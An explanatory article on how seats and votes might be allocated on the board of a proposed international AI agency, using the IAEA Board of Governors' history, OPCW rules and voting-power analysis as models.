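# Who would sit on the board of an international AI agency: seats and votes in the proposals of 2023 to 2025

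## How states are given seats and votes in an international agency

An international AI agency is a proposed treaty body that would set limits on AI development and inspect whether states keep to them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that many scholars and practitioners have proposed something like it for AI. A literature review by the Legal Priorities Project collected forty-seven proposals for new AI institutions, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals for controlling AI hardware as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres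 urged member states on 23 November 2026 to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into three components: rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. One detailed draft illustrates how much the institution would have to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the US–China draft), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than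 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The agency could also grant exemptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, mentions special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

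A state that controlled an international AI agency could decide whose data centres the inspectors visit and whose training runs go ahead. In most designs, a small governing board has that control.

### The three organs and what each decides

An inspection agency usually has a Plenary, in which all member states meet, a Board of some of those states, which runs the agency between meetings, and a secretariat of paid staff under a director. One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its Plenary normally meets once a year. The Plenary elects the Board, appoints the director, adopts the budget and reviews compliance. The 41-member Board supervises the secretariat, approves the inspection arrangements that the secretariat negotiates with each state, and considers cases of suspected cheating. It can ask a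 state to correct a problem by a deadline, and in grave and urgent cases it can bring the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The secretariat carries out the inspections and reports to the Board any doubts it cannot resolve with the state concerned.

The Plenary is formally the principal organ, but it adopts the budget that the Board submits and appoints the director on the Board's recommendation. The US–China draft goes further. Its council appoints the director itself, decides on budgets and policies, can veto the technical staff's decisions, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one state requests at another's facilities.

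### Voting rules

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. How hard a majority is to reach also depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those voting. In the OPCW's Plenary, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. On its Board, the same decision needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no.

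A quorum is the number of members who must attend before a meeting can decide anything. The OPCW sets it at a majority of the membership. In a Plenary of 150 states, that would be 76. If only those 76 attended and all voted, 51 states, about a third of the membership, could pass a substantive decision.

The blocking minority is the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. On the OPCW's Board it is 14 members. A treaty can also set it directly. In the Council of the European Union, a law normally needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. At least four states must vote against a law to block it, so that the three largest cannot block it by themselves.

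Under consensus, a decision passes if no member objects. The OPCW's Plenary must try for consensus first. If there is none, the chair puts off the vote for 24 hours and tries again, and the two-thirds rule applies only if that attempt also fails. Lockwood Payton (2010) observed that almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, and some also provide for consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. The formal rule still matters where members seldom vote, because a state that knows it would lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

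### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

A high threshold protects members from decisions they dislike and makes all decisions harder to reach. Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), works this out for a single member i of a group of N. Let N_a be the number of members who must agree before the group acts. The member faces two costs, and both depend on N_a:

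- the external cost C_i, which is what the member expects to lose through decisions that others take against its interest. It falls as N_a rises and reaches zero at unanimity, where the member can refuse anything harmful.
- the decision cost D_i, which is the time and effort of getting agreement. It rises with N_a.

The best rule for that member is the N_a at which C_i + D_i is smallest. Buchanan and Tullock explain why decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. Each member can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement when a proposal needs everyone's consent, whereas under a less demanding rule the others can turn to somebody else if one member demands too much.

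Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity, and accept the delay it causes, when a group could take away their property rights. A state would see an order to shut down a data centre on its territory in a similar way. Short-notice inspections need quicker decisions, because delay gives anyone breaking the rules time to hide the evidence. There is therefore a case for using different voting thresholds for different decisions within one agency.

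Their model also assumes that nobody can predict which members will form the deciding group. A veto for a named state breaks that assumption. The holder's external cost drops to zero, while the other members can still be outvoted and also face slower bargaining.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author presents as a rough research note, estimates that after the Second World War around 45% of organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Security bodies lean towards unanimity. The note also cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, in which those with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems. That is awkward for an AI agency, which would be a security body that needs to act fast. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), Posner and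 Sykes find every major system unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of extra votes rises with the square of their number, but concede that it may be too new or unusual to adopt soon.

### Ways of favouring some states

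The more equal way to fill a Board is to elect members by region and give each one vote. The Plenary fills each region's quota of seats for a fixed term. The OPCW's Board has nine seats for Africa, nine for Asia, five for Eastern Europe, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, ten for Western European and other states, and one that alternates between Asia and the Latin America and Caribbean region. Members serve two-year terms.

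Even this system slightly favors some states, because 16 seats within the quotas normally go to those with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Since 14 votes can block a decision of substance, those 16 states could stop any such decision by voting together.

Other agencies favour some states more openly. A permanent seat belongs to a named state unless the treaty is amended. The UN Security Council has five permanent seats, held by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and ten that rotate. A designated seat goes to a state because it has a stated quality, such as advanced technology, without a vote of all members. The IAEA has seats of this kind. Unlike a permanent seat, a designated seat can pass to another state when states' qualifications change.

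Weighted voting gives states different numbers of votes according to some measure. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, votes depend mainly on the size of a member's economy. A veto lets one member stop what all the others support. The five permanent members of the Security Council have one by treaty. A member can also have a veto in practice because it holds a large enough share of the votes. Changes to the IMF's voting shares need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone.

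The least familiar device is to divide members into chambers by interest and require a proposal to get through every chamber. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has a chamber of four large consumers of the minerals, one of four large investors, one of four exporters and one of 24 developing states. A substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority of the Council and at least a tie in each chamber, so three investor states can block a decision that the other 33 members support. Bräuninger (2003) studied this Council and argued that chambers are likely to work better than a single majority vote when the key groups have distinct interests.

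Weaker states accept weighted voting partly because strong states might otherwise stay away. According to Forethought, the United States wanted weighted voting in the Seabed Authority, did not get it, and never joined. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes the bargain at the IMF's founding in 1944, when Western powers claimed heavier votes and weak states feared that those powers might later use the votes against them. The article says that the right to block decisions and the right to leave protect weak states and give them some leverage in such bodies.

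### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Suppose a Board has three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. B seems nearly as strong as A and far stronger than C. We can check this by listing every winning coalition, meaning every group with at least 51 votes, and finding which of its members are decisive. A member is decisive if the coalition would lose without it.

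| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is decisive three times, and B and C once each. B has 49 votes and C has one, but they have equal power because either can give A the votes it lacks, and together they have only 50, too few to pass a decision without A. A therefore has a veto, although no rule grants it one.

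This count is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. The last step, according to LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index*, is to divide each member's count by the total, which gives A three-fifths of the power and B and C a fifth each. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) calls this voting system a famous example and compares the Banzhaf index with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on the order in which members join a coalition. The Shapley–Shubik index gives A two-thirds of the power and again gives B and C equal shares, a sixth each.

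The threshold matters as much as the weights. If it rises from 51 votes to 67 and each state keeps the same number of votes, A needs B, so A and B are each decisive twice and C is never decisive. Luxembourg was in C's position in the early European Economic Community. It had one vote, while the threshold and every other member's votes were even numbers, so its vote could never change the result. *Voting power* points out that if another state had joined with a single vote, the two together could have influenced a decision, and Luxembourg's power would have increased.

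The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, but states do not vote at random. If B and C are firm allies, they act as one member with 50 votes, and neither they nor A can pass anything without the other side. A fair assessment of any Board must therefore consider alliances as well as vote counts.

### Five ways a Board member could abuse the agency

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course of AI development carries more of this risk. Five obvious pathways would be open to a state with a strong position on the Board.

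1. It could shield itself from inspection. If the Board must approve a challenge inspection, a member that can stop the approval can keep inspectors out of its own facilities or an ally's. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the nuclear version, in which states with Security Council vetoes can protect themselves and their friends from referral and sanctions.
2. It could turn inspection on its rivals. Inspectors would see code, data and chips, and Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention anticipates misuse of this sort: its Board can treat "abuse of the rights" under the treaty as a compliance case.
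3. It could write itself exemptions. The ISIA draft, a 2025 treaty text that would create an International Superintelligence Agency, makes a great deal hang on them. Under If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, the treaty presumes that AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, unless the agency has explicitly authorised it.
4. It could choose a compliant director. In the US–China draft the director can change key training thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days before the council has to approve. The OPCW's rules limit its director to two four-year terms and forbid the director and staff to take instructions from any government.
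5. It could block its own removal, or any cut in its votes. The result is entrenchment, where a state keeps its position after the reason for it has gone. At the World Bank, votes follow ownership shares, which once roughly matched what members paid in. Forethought quotes the complaint that some large shareholders, the United States above all, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs.

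A state needs only the power to block a decision to shield itself or prevent its own removal. For the other three, it generally needs enough votes to pass one. But a state with a veto and no majority can still bargain for them, for instance by holding up the budget until other states accept its candidate for director.

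## How the IAEA fills the seats on its Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote and none with a veto. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them for their nuclear technology. The General Conference, the IAEA's Plenary, elects the other 22 by region. Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that founded the agency in 1957, sets out both methods.

The Board approves safeguards agreements (under which inspectors work), recommends the budget and appoints the Director General. It holds five regular meetings a year, while the Conference normally holds one. Fyhr (2024) argues in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that the Board is by far the more important body in practice, although it acts under the Conference's authority.

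### How the Board designates members

The outgoing Board designates members at least 60 days before the Conference's annual session. Article VI sets out two steps:

1. The Board picks the ten members that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". This technology includes producing source materials, which are chiefly natural uranium and thorium.
2. It then goes through eight areas of the world. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that area.

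The number of designated seats therefore depends on how many areas the ten come from. If they came from all eight, the second step would add no members, for a Board of 32. If they all came from one, it would add seven, for a Board of 39. The second step currently adds three members.

The table shows the Board for 2025–26 by area. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), a notice from the Board to the Conference, names the designated members. The other members are from the full membership list that the IAEA (2025) published after that September's election.

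| Area | Designated members | Elected members |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia, Lithuania, Romania |
| Africa | South Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger, Togo |
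| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines |

The notice does not separate the ten members designated in the first step from the three designated in the second. Five areas have only one designated member each, and three of those five members must have been designated in the second step. They are most likely Australia, Brazil and South Africa, since the other two, Russia and India, are more likely to be among the ten.

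### Who counts as "most advanced"

The IAEA Statute gives no way to measure which members are "most advanced" in the technology of atomic energy. A state might qualify through its reactors, research, fuel plants or uranium mines, and Article VI does not rank these. An AI treaty that copied the phrase would also leave open whether to judge states by their chips, models or research talent.

The outgoing Board, which includes the 13 designated members, makes the judgement. Nothing in Article VI stops those members from voting on their own return. Designation needs only a simple majority, because it is not among the decisions that require two-thirds under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*. The Board informs the Conference of the result, but the Conference does not vote on it.

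Eleven states appear in the 2025 notice and in the corresponding earlier notices (IAEA 2019, 2022, 2024): Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The states holding the other two seats vary.

One of these seats has recently passed to a different West European state each year. Switzerland had it in 2022–23, Finland in 2023–24, Belgium in 2024–25 and the Netherlands in 2025–26. (Finland's turn is inferred from the lists in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. Finland was on the Board that year, although the two-year term it won in 2021 had ended.) The West European states probably take turns and the rest of the Board accepts their choice, since it is unlikely that four countries overtook one another in nuclear technology in four years.

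Argentina and Brazil take turns in Latin America's designated seat. In 2022–23 Argentina held it, and Brazil sat on the Board as an elected member. By 2024–25 Brazil held the designated seat, and the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA elects new members to its Board of Governors* (2024) lists Argentina among the winners of that year's election. Both countries therefore stay on the Board, which leaves four of Latin America's five elected seats for the rest of the region.

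Argentina and Brazil have probably just swapped seats again. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Brazil among the states that the Conference elected on 17 September 2026. Argentina's elected term ended that month, so it has most likely taken over the designated seat for 2026–27.

A state's conduct is not a criterion for designation. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), on the Board's designations for 2026–27, calls it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continues to violate another member's sovereignty and territorial integrity. But the EU acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI and took note of it. The EU had made the same objection a year earlier, without naming Russia, in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025).

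A designated seat legally lasts one year, but most holders can count on keeping theirs. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history based on the agency's archives, reports that the United States was already describing the designated states as "de facto permanent members" in 1969.

### Elected seats and terms of office

Twenty of the 22 elected seats are reserved for particular areas, with none for North America. Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia share two, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the Far East has one.

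The other two are called floating seats. The first can go to the Middle East and South Asia, to South East Asia and the Pacific, or to the Far East. The second can go to Africa, to the Middle East and South Asia, or to South East Asia and the Pacific. In 2025–26 the first went to the Middle East and South Asia, which then had three elected members, and the second went to Africa, which had five.

Elected members serve two years, and the Conference fills 11 of their seats each September. In 2026 it chose Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. Angola's term, which allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) calls a "rotating mandate", runs to 2028.

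A member that holds one of the twenty area seats cannot be re-elected to the same category for the next term. This rule does not apply to designated members, who can return every year. It also does not apply to the floating seats, so a state can move between a floating seat and an area seat without a break. South Korea probably did this, since the Conference elected it in 2021 and again in 2023.

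Moving between elected and designated seats has a similar effect, and has extended four countries' stays from two years to three. Switzerland, Finland and the Netherlands each followed a two-year elected term with a year in the designated seat. Belgium held the designated seat first, in 2024–25, and began an elected term in 2025.

### How long an ordinary member waits

The IAEA had 178 members in September 2023, according to Fyhr, and has about 180 now. Apart from the 13 designated members, about 167 share the 11 seats filled by election each year. If turns were equal, each would serve a two-year term about once every 15 years (167 ÷ 11), with 13 years off the Board between terms.

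If the IAEA had no designated seats and all 180 members shared the 35 seats equally in two-year terms, an average of 17.5 seats would come free each year, and each member would get a turn about once every ten years. The designated seats therefore add roughly five years to an ordinary member's cycle.

Article VI allocates elected seats by area, and some members belong to no area, so they cannot sit on the Board. The VCDNP's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a web page introducing Mayhew's study, puts their number at 12. Leaving them out lowers the average from 15 years to about 14.

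States also wait very different lengths of time between terms. Romania won a seat in 2025 for the first time since its 2008–10 term (Marica, *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*, 2025). Lithuania, elected on the same day, had waited nearly 20 years, according to a statement quoted in the Ignalina Nuclear Power Plant's *Lithuania elected to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Saudi Arabia won seats in 2022 and 2025, and Pakistan in 2021 and 2024, so each spent only one year off the Board between terms.

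The wait for a seat also differs by region. In 1977, when the IAEA had 109 members, Pakistan calculated that a state in Africa or in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average, compared with under six in the other regions.

### Which decisions need two-thirds

Most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting for or against. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members. A two-thirds majority of those voting is necessary for a short list of decisions:

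- the amount of the budget
- the appointment of the Director General
- reconsidering a proposal within four months of its adoption or rejection
- amending or suspending the Board's rules of procedure
- any further category that the Board adds, which it can do by simple majority.

The Statute sets the two-thirds rule for only one of the specific decisions on this list, the budget. The Board's own rules set it for the others. The Board could therefore lower the threshold for choosing a Director General without amending the Statute, but that change would itself need a two-thirds majority.

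When all 35 members vote, a proposal that requires a two-thirds majority needs 24 votes, and 12 votes can block it. The 13 designated members can block a budget or a candidate for Director General by themselves, with one vote to spare. To get their own choice through, they need the votes of 11 elected members, while the 22 elected members need the votes of two designated members.

On ordinary decisions, the elected members are much stronger. If all 35 members vote, 18 votes are enough, so the elected members together could outvote all the designated ones. The designated members would need votes from five elected members to pass anything.

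The 13 would seldom all vote together, since they include the United States, Russia and China. A more plausible blocking group in 2025–26 was Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the eight West European members, both designated and elected, which makes exactly 12. In 1985 Belgium told the Board, with regret, that no revision of Article VI had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third".

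Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. If 30 members vote, 20 can pass it and 11 can block it. If only 24 vote, 16 can pass it and 9 can block it.

Rafael Grossi of Argentina narrowly won the two-thirds majority he needed to become Director General in 2019. He received 24 votes and Cornel Feruță of Romania received 10, according to *Agency Announces Argentina's Rafael Grossi As New Director-General* (Dalton, 2019). If two of Grossi's supporters had voted for Feruță instead, Grossi would have fallen short, with 22 of the 34 votes.

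Decisions about a state that breaks its safeguards agreement need only a simple majority. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA 2026, note to the text). Only 24 members voted for or against, so 13 votes would have been enough. The same share of support would have failed under the OPCW's rule, which requires two-thirds of all board members.

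The Board prefers to avoid votes. Diplomats in Vienna use the term "Vienna Spirit" for the habit of negotiating until everyone can accept the result, and by established practice the Board agrees even the budget by consensus. Fyhr adds that this habit has come under strain in the last few years and that votes have become more frequent, which makes the voting thresholds more important than they used to be.

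### Why the founders reserved seats for advanced states

Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France on the Board from 1958 to 1980, remembered its composition as the hardest question in the 1956 negotiations. Fyhr quotes his recollection that India and the Soviet Union wanted very broad geographical representation. The negotiators also had to fit both industrial and developing countries on a Board small enough to work efficiently.

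The IAEA's founders expected the agency to handle nuclear material itself. In the 1953 speech that led to its creation, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would find ways to allocate such material to peaceful uses. The agency would depend on states to supply the material, and the first draft of its statute, which the United States circulated in August 1955, heavily favoured those states. The draft gave five of the Board's 16 seats to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical assistance, and another five to other principal producers and contributors. The Conference would elect only six members. Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method.

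A working group of 12 states began discussing the draft in Washington in February 1956. Most of them accepted that some seats should go to the leading contributors, and a few openly called these seats permanent. The extra seats for producers were more contentious. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers, who should therefore have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers".

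In its comments on the draft, Burma feared that these seats would give some countries a monopoly. Denmark saw them as a new division of nations into unequal groups. India's delegate made the broadest attack, saying that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board and that this would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be superior in atomic energy to prove it, but the final text does not require this.

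Belgium's argument was good as long as the agency depended on uranium deliveries. It is weaker for an agency that mainly inspects, because inspectors need access to a state's facilities more than they need its supplies. States that own most of the world's advanced chips could still make a similar argument to an AI agency, since limits on AI would achieve little if those states stayed out. They might demand seats for that reason, but the argument does not answer India's objection about what they would do with them.

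The working group settled on 23 seats. Five went to the most advanced members, and each area without one of those five received a seat for its own most advanced member. India was the first to propose eight areas, and the final list was close to India's. Two seats went to producers, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one went to a supplier of technical assistance. No state could hold any of these three seats two years in a row. The Conference would elect the remaining ten members.

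Eighty-six states discussed the text in New York that autumn. The Philippines proposed turning the three seats for producers and suppliers of assistance into elected ones, but did not press for a vote. Liberia and a group led by Egypt separately tried and failed to secure more elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. The working group's members defended what they called a "delicate balance", and the conference approved the article on the Board with only minor editorial changes.

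India benefited from the compromise. It joined the first Board in 1957 as the most advanced state in South Asia, and it still has a designated seat. Belgium was not on that Board, because the two producers' seats went first to Czechoslovakia and Portugal.

Designated members held 13 of the 23 seats on the first Board, or 57%. Later amendments abolished the seats for producers and suppliers of assistance and raised the number of elected members to 22. The Board again has 13 designated members, but their share has fallen to 37%, which is still enough to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority.

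## Attempts to change the IAEA Board since 1957

Member states have enlarged the IAEA's Board three times since 1957. They approved a fourth enlargement in 1999, but it has still not taken effect. Each enlargement needed an amendment to Article VI. Two-thirds of the states voting at the Conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all member states must then formally accept it, so no single state has a veto at either stage.

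The last two columns of the table assume that every Board member votes.

| Board from | Members | Designated | Elected | Designated share | Votes that pass an ordinary decision | Votes that block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 57% | 12 | 8 |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 52% | 13 | 9 |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 35% | 18 | 12 |
| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 37% | 18 | 12 |
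| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 43 | 18 | 25 | 42% | 22 | 15 |

In 1957 the designated members had one more vote than they needed to pass ordinary decisions by themselves. In 1963 they had exactly the 13 votes they needed, and since 1973 they have needed votes from elected members as well. They have always had enough votes to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority, although in 1973 they had only the minimum.

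The designated members' share of seats fell less than it appears to, because three of the designated seats on the first two Boards were rotating seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance. Members designated as "most advanced" held 10 of the 23 seats in 1957 (43%) and 12 of the 34 in 1973 (35%).

The designated states are also largely the same as in 1957. Mayhew lists the ten designated as most advanced that year: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten held designated seats in 2025–26, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, although South Africa had lost its seat for some years in between.

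### The expansions of 1963 and 1973

The first enlargement was meant to bring more African and Middle Eastern countries onto the Board. The original Statute treated Africa and the Middle East as one area. South Africa told the Board in 1961 that the states that drafted the Statute had an unwritten understanding that one of the three floating seats would go to Africa and the Middle East and the other two to Latin America. But in 1957 Morocco stood for a floating seat and lost, and the three seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey.

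In 1961 Iraq and Mexico proposed adding two elected seats and replacing the unwritten understanding on regional seats with quotas in the Statute. Latin America would have three elected seats, and Africa and the Middle East together would have three. The Conference adopted the amendment, but at the same session it elected nobody from Africa and the Middle East, although an African candidate was standing. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend from 1962 without a vote, which some members called second-class membership. The amendment took effect in February 1963, and that year Congo, Iran and Morocco won the three seats for Africa and the Middle East.

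The second enlargement followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. That year, a conference of those states asked for a Board that better reflected geography and the views of developing countries.

By February 1970 a committee of the Board had eight rival proposals. Pakistan had suggested openly giving permanent seats to the states with nuclear weapons, since no other state could claim them. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted to reserve four seats for nuclear-weapon states and divide the other 27 by region, but neither proposal was adopted.

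The successful text grew out of an Italian proposal. It kept the designated seats for advanced technology and increased their number, abolished the seats for producers and suppliers, and made Africa an area of its own. The Board could not agree on a recommendation and sent five proposals to the Conference, which approved this one by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union had unsuccessfully backed a rival text for a Board of 31, and its ally Czechoslovakia complained that the winning proposal gave Western Europe too many permanent seats.

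### The 1977 proposal and China's seat

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia, which would have brought the Board to 39 members. Africa had 25 of the IAEA's 109 member states, or 23%, but only 15% of the Board's seats. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 states, or 15% of the membership, and 10% of the seats. The proposal would have guaranteed Africa about 21% of the Board and the Middle East and South Asia about 13%, still less than their shares of the membership.

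The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The United States wanted technological advancement and financial support for the IAEA to count alongside geography. Niger replied, much as Belgium had argued in 1956, that it would be absurd for the areas with the principal uranium producers to have no voice on the Board.

According to the IAEA's record of the debate, the sponsors had informally approached every state on the Board beforehand and found a generally favourable attitude. In 1978 they cut their request to one extra seat for each area, but this too failed to win consensus. The Conference kept asking for further consideration and consultations and never voted on the proposal.

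Senegal objected that an increase did not need unanimity, since the 1970 amendment had passed by a vote. The Conference waited for consensus, which gave opponents a veto they do not have under the Statute. A vote might still have failed, because the two areas had 41 states between them and a two-thirds majority of the full membership was 73.

China got its seat within a few months. When the People's Republic joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the number of members designated as most advanced from nine to ten. The Conference adopted the amendment that year. China took a designated seat at once, more than five years before the amendment took effect. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to add a designated one.

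One reason for the difference is that China's amendment did very little harm to the other designated members. Without it, China would probably have taken one of the nine places and displaced another member. The 1977 proposal would have ended the designated members' power to block two-thirds decisions by themselves. There were 12 of them, and they would have needed 14 votes on a Board of 39. Even under the reduced request of 1978, they would have needed 13 votes out of 36, one more than they had. The opponents talked about efficiency and technology, so this may not have been their motive, but Belgium's remark in 1985 about preserving the "blocking third" suggests that governments made such calculations.

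### The search for a formula

In 1982 Spain proposed that the number of seats rise automatically with the IAEA's membership, and that designated seats go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, according to figures the agency had verified. This would have ended both the repeated amendments and the Board's discretion over which states are "most advanced".

Spain's later version would have given the Board 44 seats. Twenty would have been designated, including seven for Western Europe, Spain's own area. Chile warned that the change would reduce Latin America's relative representation, and the Soviet Union saw no justification for such a radical step. In a paper it circulated, the United States argued that consensus would be harder to reach among 44 members and that the Board might change from an executive body into a legislative one.

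A working group under Brazil's chairmanship met nine times in the year before the 1988 Conference and tested six ways of dividing the seats among the areas:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- assessed financial contributions.

The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the test of an ideal Board. This is a reason for caution about AI proposals that would base votes on population or computing power alone. The group's only concrete result was to open some Board committees to states not on the Board, which required no amendment to the IAEA Statute.

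In 1995 the Board set up an expert group to work out criteria for designated members. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces the group's seven criteria: reactors, source material and the fuel cycle, radiation protection and safety, research, nuclear applications, international collaboration, and safeguards and non-proliferation. Each had indicators, such as the number of power reactors, the annual production of enriched uranium or the number of nuclear patents. The group marked which indicators it could count, which it could assess only with a yes or no or a rough grade, and which it could hardly measure, such as "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament".

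Members disagreed about whether the criteria for a designated seat should include financial contributions and safeguards. Including safeguards would have made designation depend partly on a state's conduct.

The criteria and indicators had broad support, but the group could not agree on how much each should count. The weights would decide which state won, because the indicators favour different states. Total nuclear generating capacity favours large countries, capacity per head favours small ones with many reactors, and a state with no power reactors at all might come first in uranium mining. Without weights, the majority on a Board could stress whichever indicators suited its candidate.

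In 1997 the Board's chairman thought that agreement on the weights was perhaps impossible and not absolutely necessary. He proposed a package that would have used the list as guidelines, expanded the Board to 41 members and assigned every state to an area. The three parts could take effect only together. African states and Morocco had their own proposals for the Board's composition, and the package failed. Mayhew knows of no comparable attempt to define the criteria since.

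### The 1999 amendment

Japan proposed a new text in 1998, and the Conference approved an amended version on 1 October 1999. It would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. Although the argument of the previous 22 years had been about elected seats, only three of the eight new seats would be elected, and five would be designated. The share of designated members would rise from 37% to 42%, and there would be 18 of them, three more than needed to block a two-thirds decision.

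The expansion would also only partly reverse the loss of representation that developing countries had complained about. Egypt pointed out in 1983 that 23 of 60 member states sat on the Board in 1957, and 34 of 103 in 1973. The Board now has 35 seats for about 180 member states, enough for 19% of them. Expanding it to 43 seats would raise that share to 24%.

The amendment has two conditions for taking effect:

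1. Two-thirds of all member states must accept it.
2. The Board must adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the Conference must confirm it. Each decision needs 90% of those present and voting.

The first condition has become harder to meet, because the IAEA calculates the two-thirds from its current membership and new states keep joining. In 2007 the amendment needed 96 acceptances, and by August of that year it had 47, according to the dates listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. In 2025 it needed 120, and by July it had 68. The shortfall therefore grew from 49 to 52. Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70.

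Reluctance among the powerful states is only part of the explanation. Five of the thirteen members designated for 2025–26 (Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States) are missing from the Dutch list, but so are Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, three of the five sponsors of the 1977 proposal. Some states now argue that the amendment is out of date. Iran wants a more thorough overhaul and has complained since 2015 about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. The United States answered such criticism by defending the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board, although it has not itself accepted the amendment.

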